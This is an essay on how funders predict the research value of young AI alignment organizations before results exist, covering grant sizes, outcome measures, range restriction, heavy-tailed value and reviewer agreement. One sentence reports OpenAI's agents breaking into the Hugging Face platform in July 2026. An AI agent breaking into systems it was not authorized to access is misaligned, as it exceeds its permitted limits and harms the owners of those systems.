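# Predicting the research value of young alignment organizations before they have results

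## What is being predicted, and how could anyone check it?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems safe and get them to do what people intend. Some of it is done at the companies that build the most capable systems, some at universities and government institutes, and a good deal at grant-funded nonprofits. Grantmakers often have to decide whether to fund an organization before it has produced anything. They have to predict which groups will do valuable research, and work out which signs, if any, would show it in advance.

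The largest bet of this kind so far is on Resolution. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and from Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit, launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described its programme as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. In July the group announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put this at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Resolution could meet both conditions without having found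 out anything about alignment.

Resolution had no results as a group when it got the money, but its people had plenty from earlier work. Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research, was chief scientist of the UK institute. Earlier, at OpenAI and DeepMind, Irving helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and is now the main alignment technique in use. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. The UK team had also funded research through the £30 million Alignment Project, which it ran. In its launch post, Resolution argues that developers need principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. It says a large organization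 that uses AI tools heavily can look for such reasons along several lines at once, but acknowledges that all of these lines could fail.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a similar case. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start RESI. The institute had not yet settled the topics of its working groups when it introduced itself publicly.

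Newcomers look quite different to a funder. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, began in 2019 as a side project of students around the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Hazell (2026) recounts in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that its first grant from Open Philanthropy was $250,000 and that its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. A more recent example is Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, which raised $150,000 on the grants platform Manifund from a single regrantor, an expert with a budget to award as they see fit. The regrantor, Joel Becker, cited a high opinion of one person's competence in a explanation on Manifund and said that colleagues had heavily influenced the decision.

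Resolution's grant is 640 times the size of that first MATS grant, and there is also far more evidence to judge it by. A funder had hardly anything to read from the students, but can read two decades of papers when considering Resolution. The funder then has to judge whether people who did good work elsewhere will do it again, together, while leading a planned staff of 40 to 80.

### Who pays, and how they choose

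*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers in the field, has rough figures for eleven funders. Their projected giving for 2026 adds up to nearly $1.8 billion, with some double counting because funders also give through one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of this, Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, for $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, which made no such grants in 2025, for $250 million. Many of the numbers are guesses, and Longview's, for instance, is a half-year total doubled. The Long-Term Future Fund, at the small end, gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000.

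The growth is recent. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

Funders usually start with a short application. Open Philanthropy (2025) asked for 300 words in a call that offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas. If the idea looks promising, a grantmaker reads a full proposal and investigates, often by asking people who know the applicants. The grantmaker then writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. Hazell, who did this at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, stresses how much grantmakers change the plan along the way. They may ask for a different budget, tie the second half of the money to milestones, or suggest a role that the applicants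 had not thought of filling. Grantmakers also look for founders for organizations they think should exist.

Coefficient Giving now runs this search as a programme called *Project Tailwind*, an open call for founders with talent scouts, bounties for successful referrals and pitch days. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, promising candidates are asked for a proposal covering their track record, capabilities and vision, and then for a short pitch meeting. Especially strong candidates can go straight to the meeting. Grants run from $200,000 for developing an idea to more than $200 million. A new organization can reach the top bracket if the foundation considers its founding team world-class, so a very large grant can depend almost entirely on the founders' past work.

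Few people take part in that decision. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving needs active approval from one person besides the investigator, and the foundation approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. In March 2026, Hazell spent 20 minutes on a low-confidence estimate that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. The bulletin's staff column adds up to a little over 100, but it counts everyone at those funders who works on AI safety. Dividing the bulletin's funding total by Hazell's narrower count gives roughly $30 million to $60 million a year for each grantmaker.

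Much more money may be on the way. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that 80 percent at $112 billion at the listing price. It also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains that this figure comes from about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, with donors spending a tenth each year. These figures cover all charitable causes, and nobody can say what share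 will go to alignment. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring 2027.

The number of organizations to choose among is harder to establish, because no one keeps a register. A compilation of public records up to June 2026 lists 24 foundings in AI safety for 2024, the most in any year, and 7 for 2025. It also lists 14 closures and changes of direction since 2005, of which only three are closures. These are the FTX Future Fund, a funder, in 2022, and in 2024 the nineteen-year-old Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and OpenAI's Superalignment team. None of the three was a small new research organization. Some of those have surely closed too, but such groups seldom announce it. The fall from 24 foundings to 7 may likewise reflect incomplete records as much as a real decline. Head counts have the same weakness. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025)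 estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, but a reader commented that dozens of organizations were probably missing from its list.

### Value, reliability, validity and base rates

The funder wants to predict *research value*, which is how much an organization's work improves the chance that advanced AI goes well, compared with what would have happened without that work. Both parts of this definition make the prediction hard to check.

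Nobody can tell from the outcome how much a group reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Lowering it from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would be an enormous achievement by the standards of philanthropy. But history happens only once, and a world without the catastrophe looks the same whether the probability was 10 percent or 9.9. Coefficient Giving warns prospective founders that the outcome they are working toward is "nearly impossible to measure".

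Comparing the world with the group to a world without it is no easier. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff, which is 7 to 13 percent of the technical field by the 2025 count. Without Resolution, those people would quite possibly have done alignment research at Timaeus or in the UK government. Resolution acknowledges in its launch post that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may add to the shortage by recruiting people other new groups need. Its research value is therefore what it produces minus what its staff, and the groups that failed to hire them, would otherwise have produced.

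*Reliability* is the extent to which independent judges give the same proposal the same score. If two grantmakers read the plan for a new institute and only one would fund it, at least one verdict depends partly on who read the plan. High reliability doesn't prove that the judges have insight, though, because two readers can agree perfectly when the same famous name has impressed them both.

*Predictive validity* is how strongly an advance judgment correlates with the later outcome. A value of 1 means the judgment put the organizations in exactly the right order, 0 means it did no better than drawing lots, and a negative value means it did worse. To measure it, someone has to record scores before the results exist and later compare them with the outcomes, ideally for rejected applicants as well as funded ones. If the comparison covers only funded groups, the correlation usually looks weaker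 than it is, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Funders of alignment research rarely have what they need to check their predictions. They seldom follow the groups they reject, and Coefficient Giving does not even expect to answer every submission to its call for founders. They also help the groups they accept with advice, introductions and bigger budgets, so a later success reflects both the accuracy of the prediction and the funder's help. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough fail because no one had time to evaluate them. Those groups missed out for a reason that had little to do with their quality. In principle, someone could look them up a few years later, and they would make a much fairer comparison than the proposals that a grantmaker read and disliked.

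The *base rate* is the share of comparable organizations that succeed, before considering anything specific to the one being judged. According to Resolution's launch post, no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build frontier AI systems, so the observed success rate is zero. But a short run of failures is consistent with a range of underlying rates. If there had been ten such organizations, each with an independent 26 percent chance of success, all ten would still have failed about one time in twenty. A funder also has to decide which organizations count as comparable. Resolution argues that the earlier groups were too small to do the engineering. If that is right, their record is weaker evidence about an organization with $160 million, but nearly every founder has some argument for why earlier failures don't apply.

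### Four questions that come apart

When people discuss whether a new organization will "succeed", they often conflate four questions: whether the group will survive, whether it will publish, whether others will use its work, and whether that work will reduce risk. Only the last question is about research value, and nobody can observe the answer.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next, as OpenAI shows. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, when it was a nonprofit. It survived, it published, and a large part of the world now uses its products. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI staff, nonetheless wrote that the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", and some people who are not critics of the foundation agree. A defender could reply that people who worked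 on safety at OpenAI, including Irving, went on to lead safety work elsewhere. The two sides agree on the first three questions but disagree completely on the fourth.

A negative answer to an earlier question doesn't settle the later ones either. A group can dissolve after two years and leave behind a method that everybody uses. It can also publish nothing and still change what an AI company does through a private briefing. This matters when interpreting evidence from other fields, because studies of start-ups mostly measure survival and sale, and studies of scientific grants mostly measure publication and citation. A founder's record might predict very well whether a team stays together, but poorly whether its theorems apply to any real system.

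### Outcome measures and how they mislead

Research value can't be observed directly, so anyone checking a forecast has to use an *outcome measure* that stands in for it. The choice of measure can make a good judge look bad. Suppose a funder's scores correlate with true research value at 0.5, citations correlate with it at 0.4, and scores and citations are otherwise unrelated. The scores will then correlate with citations at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and an evaluator would conclude that the funder can barely tell one group from another. The measure can also overstate a funder's skill. If the funder and the researchers who cite the work both favor well-known founders, scores and citations will correlate well even if neither has much to do with reducing risk.

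Survival is the easiest measure to collect, and it is relevant because a group that cannot hire, pay its staff or keep its founders working together will not do much research. But organizations also end for good reasons. The founders of Timaeus have moved to Resolution. If Timaeus stopped operating under its own name, it would count as a failure by this measure, even though its agenda had gained far more money and staff than ever before. Survival also doesn't distinguish good groups from mediocre ones when money is plentiful, because both survive.

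Citations measure the attention of other researchers. They are public, easy to count and comparable at least within a speciality, but they accumulate slowly. A new alignment group may have to decide on its direction, or ask for its next grant, long before it has many. The field's growth also makes comparison across years misleading. By one keyword count, the number of AI safety papers per year rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, so a recent paper has about ten times as many potential citers as an older one had at the same age. Pure theory collects fewer citations than a widely used benchmark, and much alignment work appears as forum posts, which citation databases mostly omit. People also cite papers for many reasons, some unrelated to safety. Papers on RLHF and related methods went from a couple of dozen a year to well over a thousand between 2021 and 2025, largely because the technique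 makes chatbots more useful.

Adoption by AI developers or governments is a more direct measure of research value. An alignment method that no developer uses cannot make a deployed system safer, and Resolution in effect applies this standard to the existing theory groups when it says that none has yet affected frontier practice. A developer's choice is also fairly independent of the funder's opinion. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped to start, to analyse the breach. An outsider can learn more about Redwood from OpenAI's choice than from another Coefficient Giving grant.

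Adoption is hard to observe. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* considers whether two qualifying organizations will publicly document their use of tools from Transluce, a nonprofit that builds software for examining AI behaviour. It concludes that the obstacle is credit, because many laboratories and government institutes already use the tools privately, but official evaluation documents tend to name testing partners and leave out the makers of the software. An evaluator who counts public mentions will therefore underrate toolmakers. Adoption also depends on more than a method's research value. Companies adopt some methods for commercial reasons, as RLHF shows, and a group with friends inside a laboratory may see its methods used sooner than a group with better methods but no such connections.

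Expert ratings can account for things that the counts miss. A knowledgeable reader can value a clean negative result, discount a much-cited paper that turned out to be wrong, and try to estimate what would have happened without the group. Evaluators have tried this on a few early alignment grants, including the first one to Timaeus. But the ratings reflect the field's deep disagreements. Someone who thinks mathematical guarantees are the only route to safety will rate Resolution's best theorem very differently from someone who thinks neural networks are too messy for them, without either making an error. The field also has perhaps 600 full-time technical researchers, so almost anyone competent to rate a group is a colleague, a rival or a possible future employee of its members. Ratings are most useful when they come from several people who had no part in the original decision and who score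 the work against criteria written down beforehand.

Later funding is a circular check on a funder's own forecasts. If a grantmaker funds a team it believes in and renews the grant two years later, with the same theory of what matters, the renewal shows that the grantmaker still believes in the team. This can happen even if the original belief was a mistake, because the first grant buys the staff, computing power and papers that make the second application look strong. Start-ups have this problem too, but they eventually have to find customers or a buyer, and nonprofits don't. The problem is worst when one funder dominates, and Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder. Later funding is still the most tempting measure, because it arrives quickly and comes in dollars. It also carries some information, since funders learn things about their grantees that outsiders never hear.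 Coefficient Giving's recruiters mention this access to private information as one of the attractions of the job.

Grant sizes also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the grantee. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety and related work will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a group whose grants doubled over that time has grown more slowly than the funder's spending. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the market value of AI companies. If so, a fall in share prices could cut the budgets of good and bad groups alike. A funding gap is also weak evidence of failure. In the discussion under the recruitment post, a grantmaker at the foundation lists reasons why a group it rates highly might still be short of money: the group wants other donors, who are scarcer; its next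 project is worthwhile but falls below the foundation's bar; it discovered a new need soon after its last grant; or no one has had time to handle its renewal.

All of these measures undercount negative results. Resolution says it will try to succeed and also look for obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and RESI wants to map what is and isn't achievable under stated assumptions. A proof that some popular safety method cannot work might be the most valuable thing either of them produces. But no developer adopts an impossibility proof. Its benefit comes from the projects that other people drop because of it, and those people may never cite it. The group that publishes the proof may also find it harder to raise money for that line of work, so using later funding as a measure would count against the group. Not every failed project is a negative result of this kind, though. A group that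 tried an approach for two years and got nowhere may have learned that the approach is hopeless, or only that the group was not very good at it, and it takes a reader who knows the subject to tell which.

Unpublished work is harder to judge, because a group with valuable secrets and a group with nothing to show look the same from outside. Resolution intends to publish openly and fast, but will first review results for dual use, meaning whether they could help someone build more dangerous systems. Hazell writes that many of Coefficient Giving's most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, and concedes that this amounts to asking for trust. Someone with access to the unpublished work could check the funder's prediction if the funder had recorded, when it made the grant, what it expected the group to find and what finding would change its mind. Resolution has promised to be more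 public about negative results, and one of its stated reasons for staying outside the AI companies is that it will be easier to be loud about obstacles if those are all it finds.

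## How much does an imperfect forecast help a funder?

A funder can work out how accurate its forecasts of research value must be to be worth making, even though it will never know exactly how accurate they are. The required accuracy depends on how much that value varies among applicants, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100 young alignment organizations apply to a funder that can afford ten equal grants. The funder scores them all and funds the top ten. The applicants' research value follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, σ (sigma), measures how unequal the applicants are. With σ = 1.5, an applicant at the 90th percentile is about 7 times as valuable as the median applicant, and one at the 99th percentile is about 33 times as valuable. The predictive validity of the scores, *r*, is their correlation with the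 logarithm of value.

The average value of the ten funded groups, relative to ten groups drawn by lot, is then

Φ(rσ − 1.28) / 0.1

The cut-off for a grant is 1.28 because a tenth of a standard bell curve lies above that point. Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The formula comes from counting each applicant in proportion to its value instead of once. This shifts the bell curve of scores to the right by rσ without changing its shape, because valuable applicants tend to score higher. The part of the shifted curve above the cut-off, Φ(rσ − 1.28), is the funded groups' share of all the applicants' value. The formula divides this share by 0.1 because a lottery would capture a tenth of the value on average.

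At r = 0.2, the ten funded groups produce 16 percent of the total value, 1.6 times what ten groups chosen by lottery would produce. The funder's ten grants therefore do as much good as sixteen awarded by lottery, even though the scores account for only 4 percent of the variation in log-value. The multiple rises to 3.0 at r = 0.5 and to 5.9 with a perfect ranking, r = 1.

The funder will still miss most of the best groups. The chance that the single most valuable applicant gets a grant is about 21 percent at r = 0.2 and 49 percent at r = 0.5, compared with 10 percent if grants are awarded by lottery. These chances depend only on how well the scores rank the applicants, so σ does not affect them.

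### Why heavy tails make weak forecasts worth having

Outcomes are *heavy-tailed* when a few cases account for most of the total value. In the formula, r and σ appear only as a product, so greater inequality among applicants makes up for a weaker forecast. With σ = 1.5, a funder whose forecast has a correlation of 0.2 could gain as much from choosing as an employer with a perfect forecast and σ = 0.3. Applicants for jobs such as cook differ in output by roughly that smaller σ, based on figures that *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd) takes from older research on job performance.

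Nobody knows σ for alignment organizations, and 1.5 is an invented value. It makes the applicants about as unequal as world incomes were in 2005, when the top 1 percent of people received 21 percent of the total. In the heavy-tailed cases that Daniel and Todd collected, the top 1 percent's share ranges from 4 percent of the papers scientists write to more than 80 percent of the value of start-ups backed by the accelerator Y Combinator. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) includes federal research awards to American biology and computer science faculty among its cases of heavy-tailed success. The table applies the formula to several values of σ, chosen to fit Daniel and Todd's figures.

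| Applicants as unequal as... | σ | Gain at r = 0.2 | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooks, by output | 0.3 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| scientists, by career citations | 0.87 | 1.3 times | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| people worldwide, by income (the example) | 1.5 | 1.6 times | 3.0 times | 5.9 times |
| Y Combinator start-ups, by market value | 3.2 | 2.6 times | 6.2 times | 9.7 times |

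The values of r and the lognormal shape are also invented, but a success rate of one in ten is realistic for research grants. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) studied a programme that funded 227 of 2,063 applications. The most doubtful assumption is probably that value never falls below zero. Some people think Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI made the world less safe, and if a few applicants could do serious harm, a forecast that screens them out is worth more than the formula implies. The example also defines value as what the grant adds, so a funder who forecasts groups' research accurately may still have no effect if those groups would have done the same work without the grant.

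Even when results are heavy-tailed, forecasts may not be, as Daniel and Todd point out, and this limits how far a funder should concentrate its money. In the example, a group whose true value is at the 99th percentile is worth about 11 times the average applicant. But a group whose *score* is at the 99th percentile has an expected value of only 1.9 times the average at r = 0.2, and 4.3 times at r = 0.5. With forecasts that weak, putting the whole budget into the top scorer gains little over spreading it across the top ten and makes the outcome much riskier. A grant the size of Resolution's therefore needs either much better evidence than these correlations represent or some advantage that only a large organization has, and Resolution's supporters can argue that it has both.

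### Why the chosen groups disappoint

The ten funded groups score on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but at r = 0.2 their log-value averages only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. This *regression to the mean* happens because a high score partly reflects luck, such as a flattering reference or a plan that happened to suit the reader, and the luck doesn't carry over into the research. A funder who took the scores at face value would expect the grants to do 5.9 times as well as a lottery, but they would do only 1.6 times as well.

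Even a funder that overrates as many applicants as it underrates will tend to be disappointed by its grants, because the overrated applicants are more likely to get them. Coefficient Giving writes in *Hits-Based Giving* that it suspects its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favor less risky grants. Choosing the applicants it rates highest would by itself make its forecasts look too optimistic among the grants it makes.

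The same thing happens when a grant comes up for renewal. A group that had a spectacular first year will probably have a less spectacular second one, even if its people and methods are just as good. Someone could easily conclude that the money had made the group complacent.

### What the funder sees among its own grantees

A funder who wants to know r will naturally compare the scores of past grantees with what they achieved. The comparison will suffer from range restriction. The grantees all scored well, so their scores hardly differ, while the luck in their results varies as much as ever. If selection depends only on the score, the correlation among the funded groups is

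r(funded) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of scores among the funded groups divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. For the top tenth of a bell curve, u is 0.41. A true correlation of 0.5 then shows up as about 0.23, and one of 0.2 as about 0.08. Scores that triple the value of a portfolio can thus look feeble in a retrospective. Statisticians more often use the formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the one they observe, and RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* gives it in that form.

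This effect appears in real data. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses 668 people who took both of the main American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.66, but at only 0.43 among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, close to the 0.41 the formula predicts. The formula can also underestimate the drop. The psychologist Robert Thorndike's test for trainee pilots correlated at 0.64 with completing the training. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) reports that this correlation fell to 0.18 among the 13 percent with the best scores, where the formula would give about 0.34.

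A near-zero correlation among grantees is therefore weak evidence that selection failed. For example, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) studied only funded grants with scores in the top fifth, and the same scores might still separate that fifth from the rest. But worthless scores would also produce a near-zero correlation, so the funder can't assume that range restriction explains it.

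Correcting the observed figure with the formula is risky. *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* (Gross and Fleischman) gives two conditions for it: the outcome must rise in a straight line with the score, with the same scatter at every score, and selection must depend on the score alone. Le and Schmidt (2006) say the second condition is almost never met. Grantmakers also go by phone calls, references and hunches that never enter the score. When they fund a low-scoring group, usually something else about it impressed them. If those impressions were right, the low scorers among the grantees will do unusually well, and the scores will look useless or even harmful.

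At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications, of which 6,830 won grants. About 15 percent of the winners would have been rejected if NIH had used scores alone. Among applications between the 35th and 40th percentiles, where lower is better, NIH staff funded fewer than one in 32, so the funded applications were very untypical of that range. The staff also negotiated changes to the projects, so the original scores were for projects that nobody carried out as proposed. Budgets and durations shrank most for the applications with the worst scores.

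The choice of comparison group can even reverse a correlation. *Past Performance as Predictor of Successful Grant Applications* (2009) reports that referees' scores correlated at 0.33 with the money received across the applicants to a Dutch research council, but negatively among the successful applicants and the top 275 unsuccessful ones. Neither correlation measures how well the applicants' research turned out.

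### The outcomes nobody has

The best remedy would be to find out what happened to the applicants who scored badly. Lindner and Nakamura argue that a proper test would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores and leave their plans unchanged. Funders don't like to fund projects they think are bad, so the outcomes of rejected applicants are nearly always missing.

Academic conferences are an exception, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) used 10,625 papers that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024 to test how a conference should fill a few extra places. When the extra places equalled 10 percent of the year's acceptances, choosing the rejected papers with the best average reviewer scores beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points of later citations. When they equalled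 1 percent, the gain was 10.7 points. Reviewers' scores therefore predicted later citations somewhat, even among rejected papers.

Even in this study, Wang could find no citation record for three in ten of the rejected papers. Wang also warns that the study measures average citation rank, which reveals little about rare, extreme successes. A funder who expects a few organizations to produce most of the value cares most about those successes.

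Rejected young organizations are harder to follow than rejected papers, which already exist. A rejected institute may never open, and then there is no research to show whether the funder was wrong. Some rejected founders find money elsewhere and would be worth tracking, but they are not a representative sample of rejected applicants, because another funder chose them, perhaps for good reasons that the first funder overlooked.

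### When the grant makes the forecast come true

If a funder's scores have no validity (r = 0) but a grant doubles the value of any group that gets one, the funded groups will end up worth twice as much as the rejected ones on average. If the scores instead have a validity of 0.2 and grants have no effect, the funded groups will be worth only about 1.8 times as much. Someone who judged the two funders by this ratio would wrongly conclude that the first was better at picking groups.

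A grant pays for the work, but it also signals to other donors that somebody has checked the group and makes recruits less nervous about joining. Sociologists of science call this kind of cumulative advantage the Matthew effect. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* offers it as one possible explanation of why the very best NIH scores seem to predict success when the scores just below them do not.

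The effect can also distort comparisons among grantees. If the funder gives its favorites larger grants, they will probably produce more, and the scores will correlate with output even if the favorites are no better than the others. Dividing output by dollars helps only if output is proportional to funding, which is rarely certain. A cleaner approach is to choose at random among applicants the funder finds hard to separate and give the winners equal grants. The difference in output between winners and losers then estimates the grant's effect. The funder can also compare scores with results separately among winners and among losers, so that differences in funding from the grant don't distort the comparison.

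### How many grants it takes to tell

Even with perfect outcome data, a funder needs a lot of grants to distinguish a weak forecast from none. The usual approximation for the number required is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real correlation (80 percent power). The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, puts correlations on a scale where random error is about the same size whatever the correlation. For r = 0.2, the required sample size is 194.

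That number assumes the funder knows the outcomes for applicants across the full range of scores. If it knows them only for the tenth it funded, a true correlation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.08 and takes about 1,100 grants to detect. The funder in the example makes ten grants a round, so it would need 110 rounds. A true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.23 and takes about 145 grants to detect.

One evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund covered 23 grants, and with a sample that small, only correlations above about 0.55 are reliably detectable. Even if the scores and outcomes of 23 grantees showed no correlation, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.41, so the data would be consistent with both a very useful forecast and one that was worse than useless.

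Heavy tails make the check even harder. The r in the example is a correlation with the *logarithm* of value. The correlation with raw value would be only 0.51 across a large pool of applicants, even for a funder who ranked them perfectly, because one group may be worth more than the other nine together. In a small sample, the correlation would depend mostly on whether the one great success happened to have a high score. An evaluator should therefore compare ranks or logarithms, even though the funder cares about the raw total.

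### The case for long shots, and how to tell if it is working

Heavy tails are also the basis of *hits-based giving*, the idea that a funder should accept many likely failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. Open Philanthropy set it out in 2016 and said it was open to funding work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail. In its example, one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and another has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so the 90 percent chance of failure does not by itself make the second grant worse.

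The essay gives several reasons to think that the best grants will often be long shots. Philanthropists don't have to satisfy voters or shareholders, so they can back ideas that governments and companies avoid, and ideas with strong evidence behind them have usually found money already. Some past grants also led to successes large enough to make up for a great many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for much of the early work on the contraceptive pill. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that these examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since failed projects are forgotten. It argues that there can't have been very many such failures, because the successful donors came from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists.

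This is a good argument for not demanding a high success rate. It doesn't show that a particular funder can pick the right long shots, and Open Philanthropy called hits "rare and probably hard to predict". In an earlier post, written when it was still GiveWell Labs, Open Philanthropy considered the likelihood of success much easier to evaluate than the upside, and hits-based giving depends on judging the upside.

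It is also hard to tell from a low success rate whether a funder selects boldly or poorly. Suppose the five most valuable of the 100 applicants in the example count as hits. Ten grants awarded by lottery would include at least one hit about 40 percent of the time, compared with a little less than two-thirds of the time for ten grants chosen by a funder with r = 0.2. Over many rounds, about 5 percent of the lottery's grants and 9 percent of the funder's would be hits, and it would take roughly 240 grants to tell the two rates apart. Both the funder and someone running the lottery could attribute their many failures to ambition, but only the funder, who has some skill, would be right.

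Coefficient Giving openly discusses bets that have not succeeded so far. Its gene-drive funding has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic preparedness money that its grantees lobbied for never came. It also lists successes, such as its early support for the protein designer David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize. But these examples don't show what share of its bets succeeded. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested comparing the records of large foundations with those of more cautious government programmes, because the newer funders' own results could take decades to arrive.

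Forecasts written down in advance are more informative than the success rate. Coefficient Giving's grant investigators estimate each grant's odds of success and track how those estimates turn out. Such estimates show that a funder can tell applicants apart only if, for example, the grants it put at 30 percent succeed more often than the ones it put at 5 percent. A funder that gives every grant a 10 percent chance, and sees 10 percent of them succeed, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown this ability.

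## Do grant reviewers agree about the same proposal?

A funder can find out within weeks whether two people make the same forecast, though it may take years to learn whether the forecast was right. For decades, public research agencies have had several people score each proposal, so there is plenty of evidence about how reliable those scores are.

NIH usually assigns each application to three reviewers, who read it independently and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The weakest applications typically go no further. A panel discusses the rest, and its members give the final scores. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has traditionally collected reviews by mail and left the decision to a program director, in some fields with advice from a panel. Most studies of agreement use scores given before any meeting, because reviewers hear one another's opinions there.

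### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from reviewers disagreeing about the same proposal. An ICC of 1 means all the reviewers of a proposal give it the same score. An ICC of 0 means two scores for the same proposal are no more alike than scores for two different proposals.

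Suppose two reviewers score each of three proposals from 1 to 7. Proposal A gets 6 and 4, B gets 4 and 4, and C gets 4 and 2. The variances within the pairs of scores are 2, 0 and 2, which average 1.33. The proposals' mean scores are 5, 4 and 3, which have a variance of 1. Because each mean averages two scores, disagreement between reviewers alone would give the means a variance of 1.33 / 2 = 0.67. That leaves 0.33 for differences between the proposals, so the ICC is 0.33 / (0.33 + 1.33) = 0.2.

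Funders rarely rely on one score, and averaging helps because the reviewers' idiosyncrasies partly cancel out. If ρ is the ICC for one reviewer, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, three reviewers reach 0.43 and ten reach 0.71. It takes twelve to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

### What the agencies' records show

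In the best-known test, from 1981, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon recruited new reviewers for 150 proposals on which NSF had already decided, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics). They ranked the proposals in each field by the new scores and treated the top half as funded. This reversed NSF's decision for about a quarter of the proposals, while coin tosses would have reversed about half. They concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and its author and half on the luck of which reviewers it got.

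Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that talk of reversals made ordinary disagreement sound dramatic. The old and new average ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66. If scores follow a bell curve, those correlations imply that 27 to 30 percent of proposals will switch between the top and bottom halves of the ranking, so the count of reversals adds no further information. Harnad also pointed out that program directors read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and nobody knows what they would have decided with the second set of reviews. Each average came from nearly four reviewers, so the correlations correspond to an ICC of about 0.3 for one reviewer.

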